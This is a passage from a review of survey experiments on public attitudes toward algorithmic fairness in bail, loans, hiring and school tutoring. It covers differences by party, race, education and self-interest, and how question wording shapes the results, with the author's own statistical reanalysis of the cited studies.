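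The full-range effects are also suspiciously similar in the two scenarios. A percentage point mattered about four times as much for loans as for crime, but the range was a quarter as wide. Respondents may have judged each number by how high it was compared with the others they had seen. If so, the coefficients depend partly on the ranges the researchers chose, and a point of crime might have counted for more if crime rates had varied only from 10% to 20%. Bansak and Paulson add that the label "crime rate" may have made that measure seem more important than a "false positive rate".

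Careless answers are less of a problem for the three-point trade, which is a ratio of two effects. Clayton and colleagues show that if such errors are unrelated to the numbers respondents see, they shrink every effect by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

### Race, party and education

The crime or default rate mattered most to respondents and the gap mattered least. This order was broadly the same across respondents' race, party, education and beliefs about AI. The paper does not break the results down by gender, although the data are public.

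Ranking the factors in the same order is fairly weak agreement, as it was in the bail survey. The gap could matter three times as much to Democrats as to Republicans and still rank last for both. But Bansak and Paulson also describe the relative sizes of the effects as mostly consistent. The notable exception is that Democrats and nonwhite respondents gave considerably more weight to errors against minorities than to errors against white people. The difference was smaller among white respondents, and Republicans weighted the two kinds of error equally.

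Because of this exception, the parties could disagree about a reform even if they cared equally about the gap in error rates. If a reform moved the rates from 20% and 40% to 30% each, someone who weights all errors equally would see no benefit except the smaller gap. A Democrat would also value the shift of errors away from minority defendants.

Race and party overlap, so Democrats' views might explain some of the difference by race, or the reverse. Unreliable answers probably don't explain the extra weight among nonwhite respondents, because Clayton and colleagues often found lower reliability in this group, which would make the group's effects look smaller than they are.

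### Judges or algorithms

When a pair contained one human and one algorithm, respondents chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points in the crime scenario and 4.3 in the loan scenario. They preferred the human for being human, because the numbers for both came from the same random draws. In the crime scenario, this preference was 12.7 points among Republicans and 4.5 among Democrats. In the loan scenario, it was about twice as large among Republicans as among Democrats.

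For careless answers to create such a party gap, Democrats would have to choose almost at random. If Republicans made the same choice 75% of the time when they saw a pair twice, which is typical, the rate for Democrats would have to be 53%, close to the 50% that coin tosses would give.

The preference for humans is also easy to outweigh. A 7.6-point difference means respondents chose the human 53.8% of the time and the algorithm 46.2%. The algorithm needs another 3.8 points to reach 50%, and each point off its crime rate adds about 1.1, so a crime rate 3 or 4 points lower should be enough. Bansak and Paulson give a figure of 8 points. They appear to have divided the whole difference by the effect on the algorithm's share, although every choice the algorithm gains is also one the human loses. They also found that no reduction in the gap could offset the preference, but by the calculation used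 here, a gap 20 to 25 points smaller might offset it.

These choices were closely related to respondents' beliefs about how algorithms and humans perform in the real world. In the crime scenario, about a third of respondents thought algorithms were both fairer than judges and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. About 40% thought judges were better on both counts, and they chose the human 63% of the time. Respondents reported these beliefs after making their choices, so the choices may have influenced their answers.

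Respondents applied nearly the same standards to humans and algorithms. The gap in false positive rates had about the same effect on their judgments of each, so unequal errors do not seem to bother people more when a computer makes them.

A later survey also found a preference for human decisions, with few demographic differences. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans on Prolific about mortgages, prison sentences, health insurance or hiring. Respondents found human decisions more acceptable than automated ones in every scenario except insurance. In hiring, 76% found human decisions acceptable, compared with 44% for automated ones.

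Bosri and colleagues compared men with women, minority with non-minority respondents, and machine learning practitioners with everyone else. They made each comparison for four scenarios and two kinds of decision-maker, for a total of 24 tests. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, and they found two. Minority respondents were less accepting of automated prison sentencing (p = 0.045), and practitioners were more accepting of automated insurance decisions (p = 0.011). With fewer than 200 people per scenario, the survey could easily have missed differences smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

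### Stated priorities and actual choices

After the ten choices, Bansak and Paulson asked respondents to rank three goals.

| Top priority | Crime scenario | Loan scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A low crime or default rate | 54% | 58% |
| Equal false positive rates for white and minority people | 26% | 24% |
| A low false positive rate | 20% | 18% |

More people named equal rates than low rates as their top priority, although low rates had affected their choices much more. Even when the researchers grouped respondents by stated priority, the gap generally remained the least important of the false positive measures.

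Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may say they value it because they think they should. A conjoint experiment makes it easier to act on an unpopular view, because someone who picks the less equal option can point to its lower crime rate. Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2022) tested this idea in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?* by comparing an ordinary conjoint experiment with one whose two options differed only in the sensitive attribute, which left respondents no other reason to give. Clayton and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that conjoint experiments have little social desirability bias.

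Another possible explanation is the wording of the three goals. Only the equal-rates goal mentioned minorities, so a respondent who mainly wanted fewer errors against minority defendants might well have ranked it first and then chosen decision-makers with low rates of those errors.

A more basic objection is that respondents never saw the gap as a number, so some may have cared about it but not bothered to subtract. To check for this, Bansak and Paulson compared people who spent more and less time on the survey, and people with and without a college degree. In each comparison, the gap had almost the same effect on both groups. In the crime scenario, the value of removing a 20-point gap could still differ by roughly 1.5 points between two halves of the sample, compared with an average value of 4.

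These checks make it less likely that haste or difficulty with arithmetic hid a strong concern for equality. But they would not reveal a problem that affected everyone equally. If hardly anyone thought to compare the two rates, for example, slow and fast respondents would both seem indifferent to the gap.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether displaying the inequality would change the result. Mourali and colleagues showed respondents the inequality as a number, and raising it from 5% to 20% increased support for equal impact by 14 points. The crime scenario's coefficients imply that a 15-point change in the gap alone would shift support by only 3 points. But Mourali and colleagues' number described errors against a named group, such as women, so respondents may have reacted to the harm as well as to the inequality. In the crime scenario, cutting the minority error rate by 15 points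 when it is the higher of the two would raise support by 15 points, but only 3 of those points come from the smaller gap.

Bosri and colleagues also stated the inequality outright, but in words. Their respondents chose among four versions of an automated system, ranging from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate. Most chose accuracy over fairness in every scenario except hiring. People can therefore prefer accuracy even when the inequality is visible, although favouring brunettes probably strikes them as less serious than racial discrimination.

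### Differences in level and differences in responsiveness

The 2025 experiment found a wide party gap in support for equal impact, while Bansak and Paulson found that the parties had similar priorities. The results are compatible, because two groups can differ over a trade-off in two ways. Suppose a group's support for the fairer option follows

support = a − b × (points of accuracy lost)

Here a is the group's level of support when the option involves no loss of accuracy, and b is its responsiveness, or how much support falls with each point of accuracy lost. If one group's support falls from 80% to 55% as the loss grows from 5 to 20 points, and another's falls from 50% to 25%, the groups are equally responsive but 30 points apart in level. They would therefore make different decisions over a wide range of accuracy losses.

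Party differences in the 2025 experiment were mostly of this kind. In their actual choices, Democrats picked equal impact about 19 points more often than Republicans did. On average, each extra point of accuracy loss reduced support by about 1.7 points. If that rate holds for both parties, equal impact would have to be roughly 11 points more accurate for Republicans to choose it as often as Democrats did.

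When Bansak and Paulson paired two judges or two algorithms, both options came from the same random pool and respondents had to pick one, so every group chose exactly half of the options it saw. Groups could differ only in how they responded to the numbers, and mostly they did not. When one option was a human and the other an algorithm, respondents could also favor one label over the other, and the parties differed in how often they chose the algorithm. The small differences in how the parties responded to the numbers therefore do not show that they would agree about a policy called "equal impact".

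The two experiments found similar exceptions. In the 2025 study, Republicans responded less than Democrats to the size of the disadvantage, and in the 2024 study, Republicans gave no extra weight to errors against minorities. Both results suggest that the parties respond differently to harm that falls on a disadvantaged group, but similarly to overall performance.

Calling an option "equal impact" can create differences in overall support, because people can favor or oppose the idea before they look at the numbers. But some people may object to the method, adjusting for group membership, rather than the name. Bansak and Paulson showed participants only the results, so someone with that objection could choose a decision-maker with equal error rates without learning how it achieved them.

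A new experiment could test whether the party gap comes from the methods' names or from the methods themselves. Everyone would see the same pairs of error rates. A random third of respondents would see only these numbers, another third would also see the names, and the rest would also see a description of each method without its name. If the party gap appeared only with the names, a neutral label might remove much of the disagreement. If it appeared with the descriptions, the parties would still disagree about whether an algorithm may treat groups differently to make its errors more equal.

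## Race, income and personal stake: hiring, bail and school tutoring

In the 2025 experiment on accuracy and equal impact, Black respondents chose equal impact more often than white respondents. One possible reason is self-interest, where people prefer the algorithm that is more likely to help them. Another is that people want others in their group to be treated well, even in decisions they will never face themselves. A third is that people may support help for the groups they consider disadvantaged, and Black and white Americans may disagree about which groups those are. Three studies help distinguish these explanations. One covers hiring and bail, another covers school tutoring, and the third uses a test that respondents themselves passed or failed.

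### Favouring the marginalised, the privileged or nobody

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, surveyed 598 Americans on Prolific about hiring and another 595 about bail. In both experiments, an algorithm had learned from past human decisions and recommended whom to interview or release. Each participant read about one of four versions, chosen at random:

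- The affirmative algorithm was more likely to recommend members of historically marginalised groups than other people with similar qualifications or criminal records.
- The discriminatory algorithm was more likely to recommend members of historically privileged groups.
- The equal treatment algorithm, which the researchers call "fair", was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group.
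- The description of the fourth algorithm did not mention groups.

The descriptions of the algorithms did not use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory". They named no group, so participants had to decide for themselves who was marginalised. Participants rated the algorithm's fairness and their trust in it from 0 to 6, and its objectivity and their support for it from −3 to 3.

Participants in both experiments rated equal treatment as fairest. In hiring, they rated it 1.2 points fairer than the affirmative algorithm, which favoured the marginalised, and 2.1 points fairer than the discriminatory one, which favoured the privileged. In bail, the gaps were 2.0 and 2.2 points, so participants saw little difference in fairness between the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms. The type of algorithm explained between 14% and 24% of the variation in ratings, after allowing for the other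 factors in the model.

Participants' own traits mattered much less. In the hiring experiment, ratings of the different algorithms varied with participants' politics, and in the bail experiment they varied with participants' race. Each of these interactions explained only 2% to 3% of the variation. Gender had no significant interaction with the type of algorithm in either experiment.

An interaction of 2% or 3% can still mean large differences between groups. The next table combines the published averages, gaps and slopes to estimate how much more participants supported one algorithm than another, in points on the seven-point scale.

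| Participants | Equal treatment compared with affirmative | Affirmative compared with discriminatory |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring: most conservative | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Hiring: most liberal | +0.7 | +1.9 |
| Bail: white | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Bail: non-white | +1.0 | +1.2 |

All four groups supported equal treatment more than the discriminatory algorithm, by at least a point, but they differed on the affirmative algorithm. Liberals in hiring and non-white participants in bail clearly preferred it to the discriminatory algorithm, while conservatives in hiring and white participants in bail supported both about equally little.

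In Lima and colleagues' data, liberals judging hiring algorithms and non-white participants judging bail algorithms both supported the equal treatment algorithm more than the affirmative one, although the paper says they rated the two equally. The gaps in their fairness ratings were even wider, at about 1.2 and 1.4 points respectively. The estimate for liberals assumes that ratings change steadily along the political scale, but the estimate for non-white participants does not. With about 50 non-white participants per algorithm, a gap of a full point is unlikely to be due to chance.

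The one possible exception to the null result for gender is in hiring, where men rated the equal treatment algorithm 0.65 points fairer than other participants did. This resembles men's greater preference for equal treatment in the 2025 accuracy experiment, but the gender gap did not vary significantly between algorithms (p = 0.17), so the evidence is weak.

### Does race matter more in bail than in hiring?

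Showing that the racial gap differs between bail and hiring requires a test of the difference between the two gaps. A significant gap in bail and a non-significant one in hiring are not enough, because the gaps could be almost the same size, with one just reaching significance and the other just missing it.

Non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm 0.79 points fairer than white participants did in bail, and 0.26 points fairer in hiring. The standard errors are 0.285 and 0.283. The difference between the gaps is 0.53, and its standard error is

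√(0.285² + 0.283²) = 0.40

The difference is therefore 1.3 standard errors from zero, below the threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. The table shows the same calculation for the other three ratings.

| Rating of the affirmative algorithm | Racial gap in hiring | Racial gap in bail | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Trust | −0.02 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
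| Objectivity | 0.02 | 1.06 | 0.006 |
| Support | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.28 |

The racial gaps in trust and perceived objectivity are probably larger for bail, although only the objectivity result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. The gaps in fairness and support could be the same in both domains.

The evidence that politics matters more in hiring than in bail is even weaker. Each step towards the liberal end of the scale widened the difference in support between the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms by 0.55 points in hiring and 0.23 points in bail, but these figures do not differ significantly (p = 0.10). On the other three ratings, the results of the two experiments were closer together. Politics may therefore divide people in both domains.

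Lima and colleagues suggest that the racial gap appeared in bail because Americans associate injustice in criminal courts mainly with race, while debates about hiring also concern gender and sexual orientation. They also point out that job candidates compete with each other, so interviewing one can mean turning another away, whereas releasing one defendant does not keep another in jail.

The difference between hiring and bail counts against self-interest as the explanation for the racial gap. White participants have more to lose from an affirmative algorithm in hiring, where applicants compete for jobs, and most people who answer online surveys are more likely to apply for a job than to face a bail hearing. Self-interest should therefore produce a larger gap in hiring, but the estimated gap was larger in bail on all four ratings. Politics is also unlikely to explain the gap in bail, because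 conservative and liberal participants rated the affirmative algorithm almost the same in that setting.

### Who counts as marginalised

Participants also wrote down which groups they considered historically marginalised in the United States. In the hiring experiment, 79% named racial or ethnic groups, compared with 84% in the bail experiment. About 31% mentioned women or men in the hiring experiment, compared with 15% in the bail experiment. Poor people were mentioned by 21% in the bail experiment, twice the share in the hiring experiment.

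The answers varied with politics and race much as the ratings did. With each step towards the liberal end of the scale, the odds of naming a racial group rose by a factor of 1.6 in hiring and 1.5 in bail. White participants were less likely than others to name racial groups in the bail experiment, but not in the hiring experiment. Lima and colleagues conclude that people disagree about affirmative algorithms because they disagree about who is marginalised.

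This is plausible, but the researchers did not report whether participants who named more groups also rated the affirmative algorithm more highly. Gender does not fit the explanation well. In the hiring experiment, the odds of mentioning women or men were three times as high among women and non-binary participants as among men. Yet they supported the affirmative algorithm almost exactly as much as men did, with a margin of error of about half a point. Perhaps they thought of women as marginalised but pictured a racial minority when they read about the algorithm.

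If beliefs about injustice drive attitudes, changing those beliefs should change the attitudes. Before learning about the algorithm, about a third of the participants read two paragraphs on the long history of discrimination in hiring or bail, and then rated how fair such decisions are. Another third only gave the rating, and the rest did neither. The three groups' ratings of the algorithms did not differ significantly.

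The paragraphs did lower opinions of the courts in the bail experiment, where people who read them rated bail decisions about half a point less fair than people who gave only a rating. The readers apparently accepted the information without changing their view of the algorithms. The hiring experiment was a weaker test, because the paragraphs barely changed opinions of hiring, and the researchers recruited the people who read them a week after the others. With about 50 people for each combination of algorithm and information, either experiment could also have missed a half-point change in ratings of the affirmative algorithm.

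The average might also hide opposite changes in different groups. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment with 716 people about a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. Information about past injustice in hiring made white participants more negative about this algorithm and participants from racial minorities more positive.

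Group interest can't easily explain why people from racial minorities became more favourable to an algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. The researchers suggest that reminders of human bias make an algorithm look objective by comparison. In the same experiment, participants who believed more strongly in systemic injustice found the algorithm less fair and trusted it less. This fits the explanation based on belief, but the association does not show that the belief caused the judgement.

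### Parents and scarce tutors

School tutoring is a better test of group interest because earlier research gives some idea of which families gain from each method of choosing pupils. *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) uses AmeriSpeak, a probability-based panel of US residents. Of the 5,606 people who answered in November 2021, it analyses the 4,378 who were or had been parents of school-age children. It is one of the few studies of attitudes to algorithms with a sample that arguably represents a national population.

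Parents read about a school district that could afford tutors for only 15% of the pupils who had fallen behind. The district was considering an algorithm to predict which pupils were likely to repeat ninth grade. Each parent compared it with one of four existing methods, chosen at random: a lottery with better odds for pupils in need, a simple cut-off based on test scores and family income, requests from parents, or the judgement of school counsellors. All five methods took account of school performance and family finances.

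In every comparison, a majority of parents considered the algorithm fairer. The share was 81% when the alternative was the lottery and 61% when it was the cut-off, but only 54% to 56% when it was counsellors or parents' requests. Many parents were unsure. On a scale from 1 (the existing method is definitely fairer) to 5 (the algorithm is definitely fairer), the average was between 3.0 and 3.2 for every alternative except the lottery.

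The next table shows the percentage of parents who considered the algorithm fairer, by education.

| Alternative | High school or less | College degree or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 80% | 83% |
| Cut-off | 59% | 67% |
| Counsellors' judgement | 48% | 64% |
| Parents' requests | 40% | 70% |

The results by income were similar. Politics mattered mainly for parents' requests, where 62% of liberals and 32% of conservatives considered the algorithm fairer. Before collecting the data, Johnson and Zhang had predicted that race would shape these judgements, but they found few consistent differences between racial groups.

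The split by education is the opposite of what group interest would predict. Earlier research has found that schools respond more readily to affluent parents, who are more likely to press for help. If parents followed group interest, those with less education would therefore prefer an algorithm to a system of requests, and those with more education would prefer requests.

Parents' written explanations suggest another reason for the split. Nearly all wanted tutors to go to the pupils with the greatest need, but they disagreed about how to identify those pupils. Supporters of the algorithm thought using impersonal data would prevent favouritism and help identify children whose parents do not ask for help. Supporters of requests or counsellors thought people who know a child notice things that are missing from the data. Conservative and less educated parents were more likely to take the second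 view. So were Black and Hispanic parents, although their overall choices did not consistently differ from those of white parents.

Self-interest could still play a part if parents misjudge which method would help them. A mother without a degree might be confident that the school would grant her request, despite the research on parents like her. Johnson and Zhang did not ask parents which method would be best for their own child, so the survey can't rule this out.

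### Who turned against the algorithm

After choosing, parents read that the district had adopted the algorithm and later found a serious flaw in it. Pupils whose families had moved often had no test scores or grades from their old districts, so the algorithm wrongly rated them as having low need and never recommended them for a tutor. Many of these pupils came from lower-income families.

Before this update, 63% of parents considered the algorithm fairer than the alternative. Afterwards, 43% thought the district should use it. Of those who had initially considered it fairer, 37% now recommended against it. The table shows how this last figure varied between groups.

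| Comparison | Difference in the share who turned against the algorithm | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less, compared with college | 9.9 points higher | < 0.001 |
| Income under $30,000, compared with over $100,000 | 7.7 points higher | 0.004 |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | 3.0 points lower | 0.24 |
| Black parents, compared with white parents | 3.6 points higher | 0.24 |
| Hispanic parents, compared with white parents | 4.7 points higher | 0.07 |
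| Asian parents, compared with white parents | 8.9 points lower | 0.03 |

Johnson and Zhang found that parents with less education and low incomes reacted most strongly. They had expected the strongest reactions from more educated and more liberal parents, because earlier surveys found these groups more concerned about unequal treatment. Johnson and Zhang take the result as a sign that people object more when an algorithm harms families like their own.

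A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that less educated parents were less favourable to the algorithm from the start, when 57% considered it fairer, compared with 71% of parents with a college degree. Those 57% probably included more people who preferred it only slightly, and a slight preference is easier to reverse.

A rough model shows how much this could matter. Suppose opinions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, people favour the algorithm if their opinion is above a fixed point, and the update lowers everyone's opinion by the same amount. A shift large enough to change the minds of 34% of college-educated supporters, as in the survey, would change the minds of 43% of less educated supporters, close to the actual 44%. The model also reproduces more than half of the gap by income. The results by education and income are therefore weak evidence that people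 reacted more strongly on behalf of their own group.

The same model changes the result for politics. At first, 57% of conservatives favoured the algorithm, compared with 66% of liberals. Under the model, the share who turned against it should therefore have been about 6 points higher among conservatives, but it was slightly lower. Liberals may have been more sensitive to the bias after all, as Johnson and Zhang predicted. A better test would ask everyone, including the algorithm's initial opponents, to rate it on the same scale before and after the update.

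### When the algorithm judges the respondent

Parents in the tutoring survey and participants in the hiring and bail experiments judged algorithms that had made no decision about them. An earlier experiment, reported in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020), gave people a personal stake. The researchers told 579 American workers on Mechanical Turk that the platform was trying out an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. They then told each worker that the algorithm had passed or failed them. The results were random, as the researchers explained at the end.

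Before getting their result, workers saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. In one version, the rates were between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group. In the other, they were 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and ranged from 0.7% for white people to 14.1% for people in the "other" racial category.

Failing lowered a worker's fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Seeing the unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62). The worker's own result had more than twice the effect of large inequalities between groups, although different error rates could have changed this comparison.

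Failing lowered workers' ratings of the algorithm even when they had expected to fail (p = 0.02). Those who had expected to pass might reasonably have taken a failure as evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes and lowered their ratings without any self-interest, but that can't explain the whole effect.

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, found a similar effect in imagined disputes at work. In their first study, with 177 students in Asia, an unfavourable decision lowered fairness ratings by 1.8 points on a seven-point scale for a human manager and by 0.9 for an AI system. In the second, with 421 American workers, the drops were 2.4 and 1.5. People seem to forgive an AI system more readily than a human for an unfavourable decision, but they still consider it less fair than one that decides in their favour.

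In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, gender, education, age and race had no significant effect on the average rating, but the effect of failing depended on gender and education. Men and women who passed gave nearly the same ratings, while among those who failed, men's ratings were about half a point higher than women's. Averaged over both results, the gender gap was 0.2 points and not significant, so comparing averages alone would have missed the difference among those who failed. Failing also lowered ratings by 1.1 points more among workers without a bachelor's degree than among those with a postgraduate degree.

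These differences need confirmation. Wang and colleagues tested 22 interactions between the workers' traits and the two experimental factors, and three were significant. Chance alone would produce about one, and none of the three would pass a Bonferroni correction. Only 70 workers had a postgraduate degree, and about half of them failed.

The error-rate tables also allow a test of group interest. If people care most about their own group, women should have reacted more strongly than men to a table in which the algorithm made four times as many mistakes about women. The estimated difference was instead 0.1 points in the opposite direction. But the margin of error was about half a point, larger than the average effect of the unequal error rates, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The tables also did not show whether the mistakes were wrongful passes or wrongful failures,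 so some women may not have seen the higher error rate as a disadvantage.

### Self-interest, group interest or belief

Self-interest is the explanation with the strongest experimental support, but only for people whom the algorithm has just judged. It may help explain why people who had attended a bail hearing considered some facts less fair to use, if many of them attended as defendants. It doesn't explain most of the demographic gaps in surveys well, because respondents have nothing to gain from their answers and often can't tell which algorithm would help them. A company that asks its own applicants or customers whether its algorithm is fair should expect the answers to depend on whom it has accepted.

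The evidence that people favour algorithms that benefit their own group is mixed. The racial gap in views on bail fits this pattern, but even non-white participants, whom an affirmative algorithm would presumably help, gave more support to equal treatment. Women did not favour the affirmative hiring algorithm more than men did, and less educated parents preferred a method that tends to favour more affluent families.

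Beliefs fit more of the results than personal stake does. Liberals viewed affirmative algorithms in hiring more positively than conservatives did, even though such algorithms would not favour liberals as a group. Liberals were also more likely to see racial minorities as marginalised. In the tutoring survey, attitudes were associated with beliefs about who is disadvantaged and whether data or personal knowledge is the better guide to a child's needs. But all this evidence is correlational, and the one attempt to change attitudes to affirmative algorithms by giving people information about injustice had no detectable effect.

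An experiment could separate belief from group interest by naming the group that the algorithm favours. Black respondents would first say which groups they consider disadvantaged. Several weeks later, they would read about an algorithm that prioritises either Black applicants or applicants with disabilities, chosen at random. If group interest matters most, support should be much higher when the algorithm prioritises Black applicants. If belief matters most, respondents who consider both groups disadvantaged should support the two versions about equally. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 350 Black respondents who consider both groups disadvantaged, but the hiring and bail experiments together had only 172 Black participants.

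## How wording and format change the answers

Two American studies tested which fairness criterion people prefer for algorithms in the criminal courts, and got different results. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found that equal outcomes best fitted most people's choices. A year later, Harrison and colleagues found that people preferred equalising false positive rates to equalising accuracy and, in one version of the question, to equalising outcomes. Both teams recruited on Mechanical Turk, so the difference probably comes from the questions. If a question's format can change which criterion people prefer, it may also change whether men and women, or liberals and conservatives, seem to disagree.

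### Twenty comparisons or one

Srivastava and colleagues showed 100 people up to 20 comparisons about predicting crime, and another 100 a similar series about skin cancer. Each comparison showed ten people of different races and genders, the actual outcome for each person, and what two algorithms had predicted. Respondents chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory.

A computer program then worked out which criterion best explained each person's choices: equal outcomes, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates or equal predictive values. It started by treating the four as equally likely. After each answer, it updated these probabilities and picked the next comparison to best separate the criteria. In simulations, this method needed about 20 comparisons, while choosing them at random took at least 600.

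The program matched 80% of respondents to equal outcomes in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, with a probability above 80% for each match. Most of the others fitted none of the four criteria well. These results contradicted the researchers' preregistered predictions that people would want equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine.

Harrison and colleagues gave each person a single pair of bail algorithms. Each of the six trade-offs came in two versions, one that disadvantaged white defendants and one that disadvantaged Black defendants, so only about 42 people saw each version. When white defendants were worse off, 54% preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, and 15% preferred equal accuracy. When Black defendants were worse off, the figures were 57% and 18%. The rest were unsure.

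The two studies directly contradict each other only on whether people prefer equal outcomes or equal false positive rates. When white defendants were disadvantaged, 47% of Harrison and colleagues' respondents preferred equal false positive rates and 16% preferred equal outcomes. Neither option had a significant lead when Black defendants were disadvantaged.

| | Srivastava and colleagues | Harrison and colleagues |
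|---|---|---|
| Main question | Which algorithm is more discriminatory? | Which algorithm would you choose? |
| Display | Ten individuals, with real and predicted results | Bar charts with a percentage for each race |
| Comparisons per person | Up to 20 | One |
| Overall accuracy | The same for both algorithms | Sometimes different |
| Could respondents be unsure? | No | Yes |
| Equal false positive rates among the criteria? | Not in the main experiment | Yes |

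The last row matters because the program could only match people to criteria on its list. Every mistaken flag also adds to a group's total flags, so someone looking for mistaken flags would often choose the same algorithm as someone looking for unequal outcomes. The program might then have matched both to equal outcomes. A further run gives some evidence against this. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced equal outcomes with other criteria, including equal false positive rates, the program could not confidently match most people to any criterion.

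Harrison and colleagues suggest that the pictures led respondents to favour equal outcomes because that criterion is the easiest to check. A respondent only has to count the flags in each group. To compare false positive rates, the respondent must find the people in each group who did not reoffend, count how many of them the algorithm flagged, and divide. With ten people in the picture, one mistake can change a group's rate by a third or a half.

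Srivastava and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving 20 people a version that calculated all four measures for them. In the crime scenario, 17 of the 20 still matched equal outcomes. In the cancer scenario, only 9 (45%) did, compared with 73% in the main experiment. If both experiments used the same threshold for a match, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. The cancer results suggest that the display affected people's answers, although the researchers concluded that it did not.

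The bar charts were also flawed, because the two algorithms they compared differed in accuracy. The algorithm with equal false positive rates was right for 79% of one race and 53% of the other, while the second algorithm was right for 61% of both. If the two groups are the same size, the first algorithm is right 66% of the time and the second 61%. Some people may therefore have chosen equal false positive rates because that algorithm made fewer mistakes overall.

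### Words, stakes and missing options

Asking whether an algorithm is discriminatory also differs from asking which algorithm people would choose. Before making their choice, Harrison and colleagues' respondents rated how fair and how biased each algorithm was. The two ratings were related, but 39% rated at least one algorithm as both at most somewhat biased and at most somewhat fair. One of them explained that wrongly denying bail to 35% of both races was not biased, because the rate was equal, but that 35% was still a high error rate. A question about discrimination directs attention to differences between groups, while a question about fairness, or about which algorithm to use, also lets respondents object to the number of mistakes.

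The stakes matter too. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose among three algorithms.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Compromise | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Most equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

People gave more weight to accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu, and more when it helped set jail time than when it helped set bail. In the 2025 experiment on loans, insurance and healthcare, however, severe consequences made people slightly more likely to choose the equal impact algorithm. The way the scenarios were described may explain the difference. People answering the cancer question were told that any mistake could have serious consequences for the patient, which is a reason to want fewer mistakes. Participants in the 2025 experiment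 read about what happens to people who are denied a loan or treatment, which may have drawn attention to the disadvantaged group.

The answer options that a question leaves out also affect the result. Between a quarter and a third of the people who compared equal false positive rates with equal accuracy were unsure. If Harrison and colleagues had forced them to choose and they had split evenly, the result would have been about 69% to 31% in both versions, which would have looked like a clear public preference. When the researchers offered a human judge as an alternative to both algorithms, 66% chose the judge in the version that disadvantaged Black defendants and 80% did in the other. Republicans in the 2024 experiment preferred human decision-makers more strongly than Democrats did, so a survey that offers only algorithms could miss a political difference.

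The same problem came up in research on self-driving cars. The Moral Machine, an online game reported by Awad and colleagues in 2018, asked players whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Harrison and colleagues describe it as a study of how answers vary between cultures when the people at risk differ demographically. In a 2020 reply, Bigman and Gray argued that the results look different once people can also say that the car should treat everyone equally. Without that option, a player who thinks gender should not matter still has to choose between saving a man and saving a woman, and that choice can look like a preference for one of them.

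### Telling people what a fact does

The studies compared so far differ in several ways at once. Changing only one part of the question is a cleaner method. For *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers whether it is fair to use each of nine facts to predict reoffending. They asked about each fact three times: with no further information, assuming it makes the prediction more accurate, and assuming it makes Black people more likely than white people to be rated high risk.

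| Fact | Fair to use | Fair if it improves accuracy | Fair if it increases racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Support for using race doubled when people assumed that it improves accuracy, and support for using gender more than doubled. Some later accounts wrongly give the increase for race as 17% to 42%, taking the 17% from the question about disparity. The ranking of the facts by support hardly changed, so comparing only the rankings would miss the effect of the wording. Using gender had majority support in only one of the three versions of the question.

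The same people answered all three questions, which makes the comparison precise but its purpose obvious. Someone who has just called the use of race unfair and then reads the same question with a benefit added may feel that the researchers expect a different answer. Giving each version to different people would avoid this.

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* helps explain why a few words about accuracy have such a large effect. For the paper, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects, such as a defendant's friends and school record. In a pilot, 74% of the explanations people gave for their judgements mentioned whether the information was relevant to the decision. Respondents disagreed about which information was fair to use mostly because they held different beliefs about it, and much less because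 they reasoned differently from the same beliefs. Telling respondents that a piece of information improves accuracy replaces some of those differing beliefs with a common assumption.

Beliefs about whether the information leads to unequal outcomes did not significantly predict fairness judgements in that study. Yet in the 2016 survey, support for using every fact fell when the question mentioned racial disparity. Perhaps many people don't consider disparity until a question mentions it.

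Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, tested how firmly people believe that an algorithm should ignore race and gender. Many respondents said they preferred such "blind" algorithms, but respondents no longer saw blindness as a moral requirement when it made members of marginalised groups worse off. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that people value blindness as a way to protect marginalised groups, not as an absolute principle.

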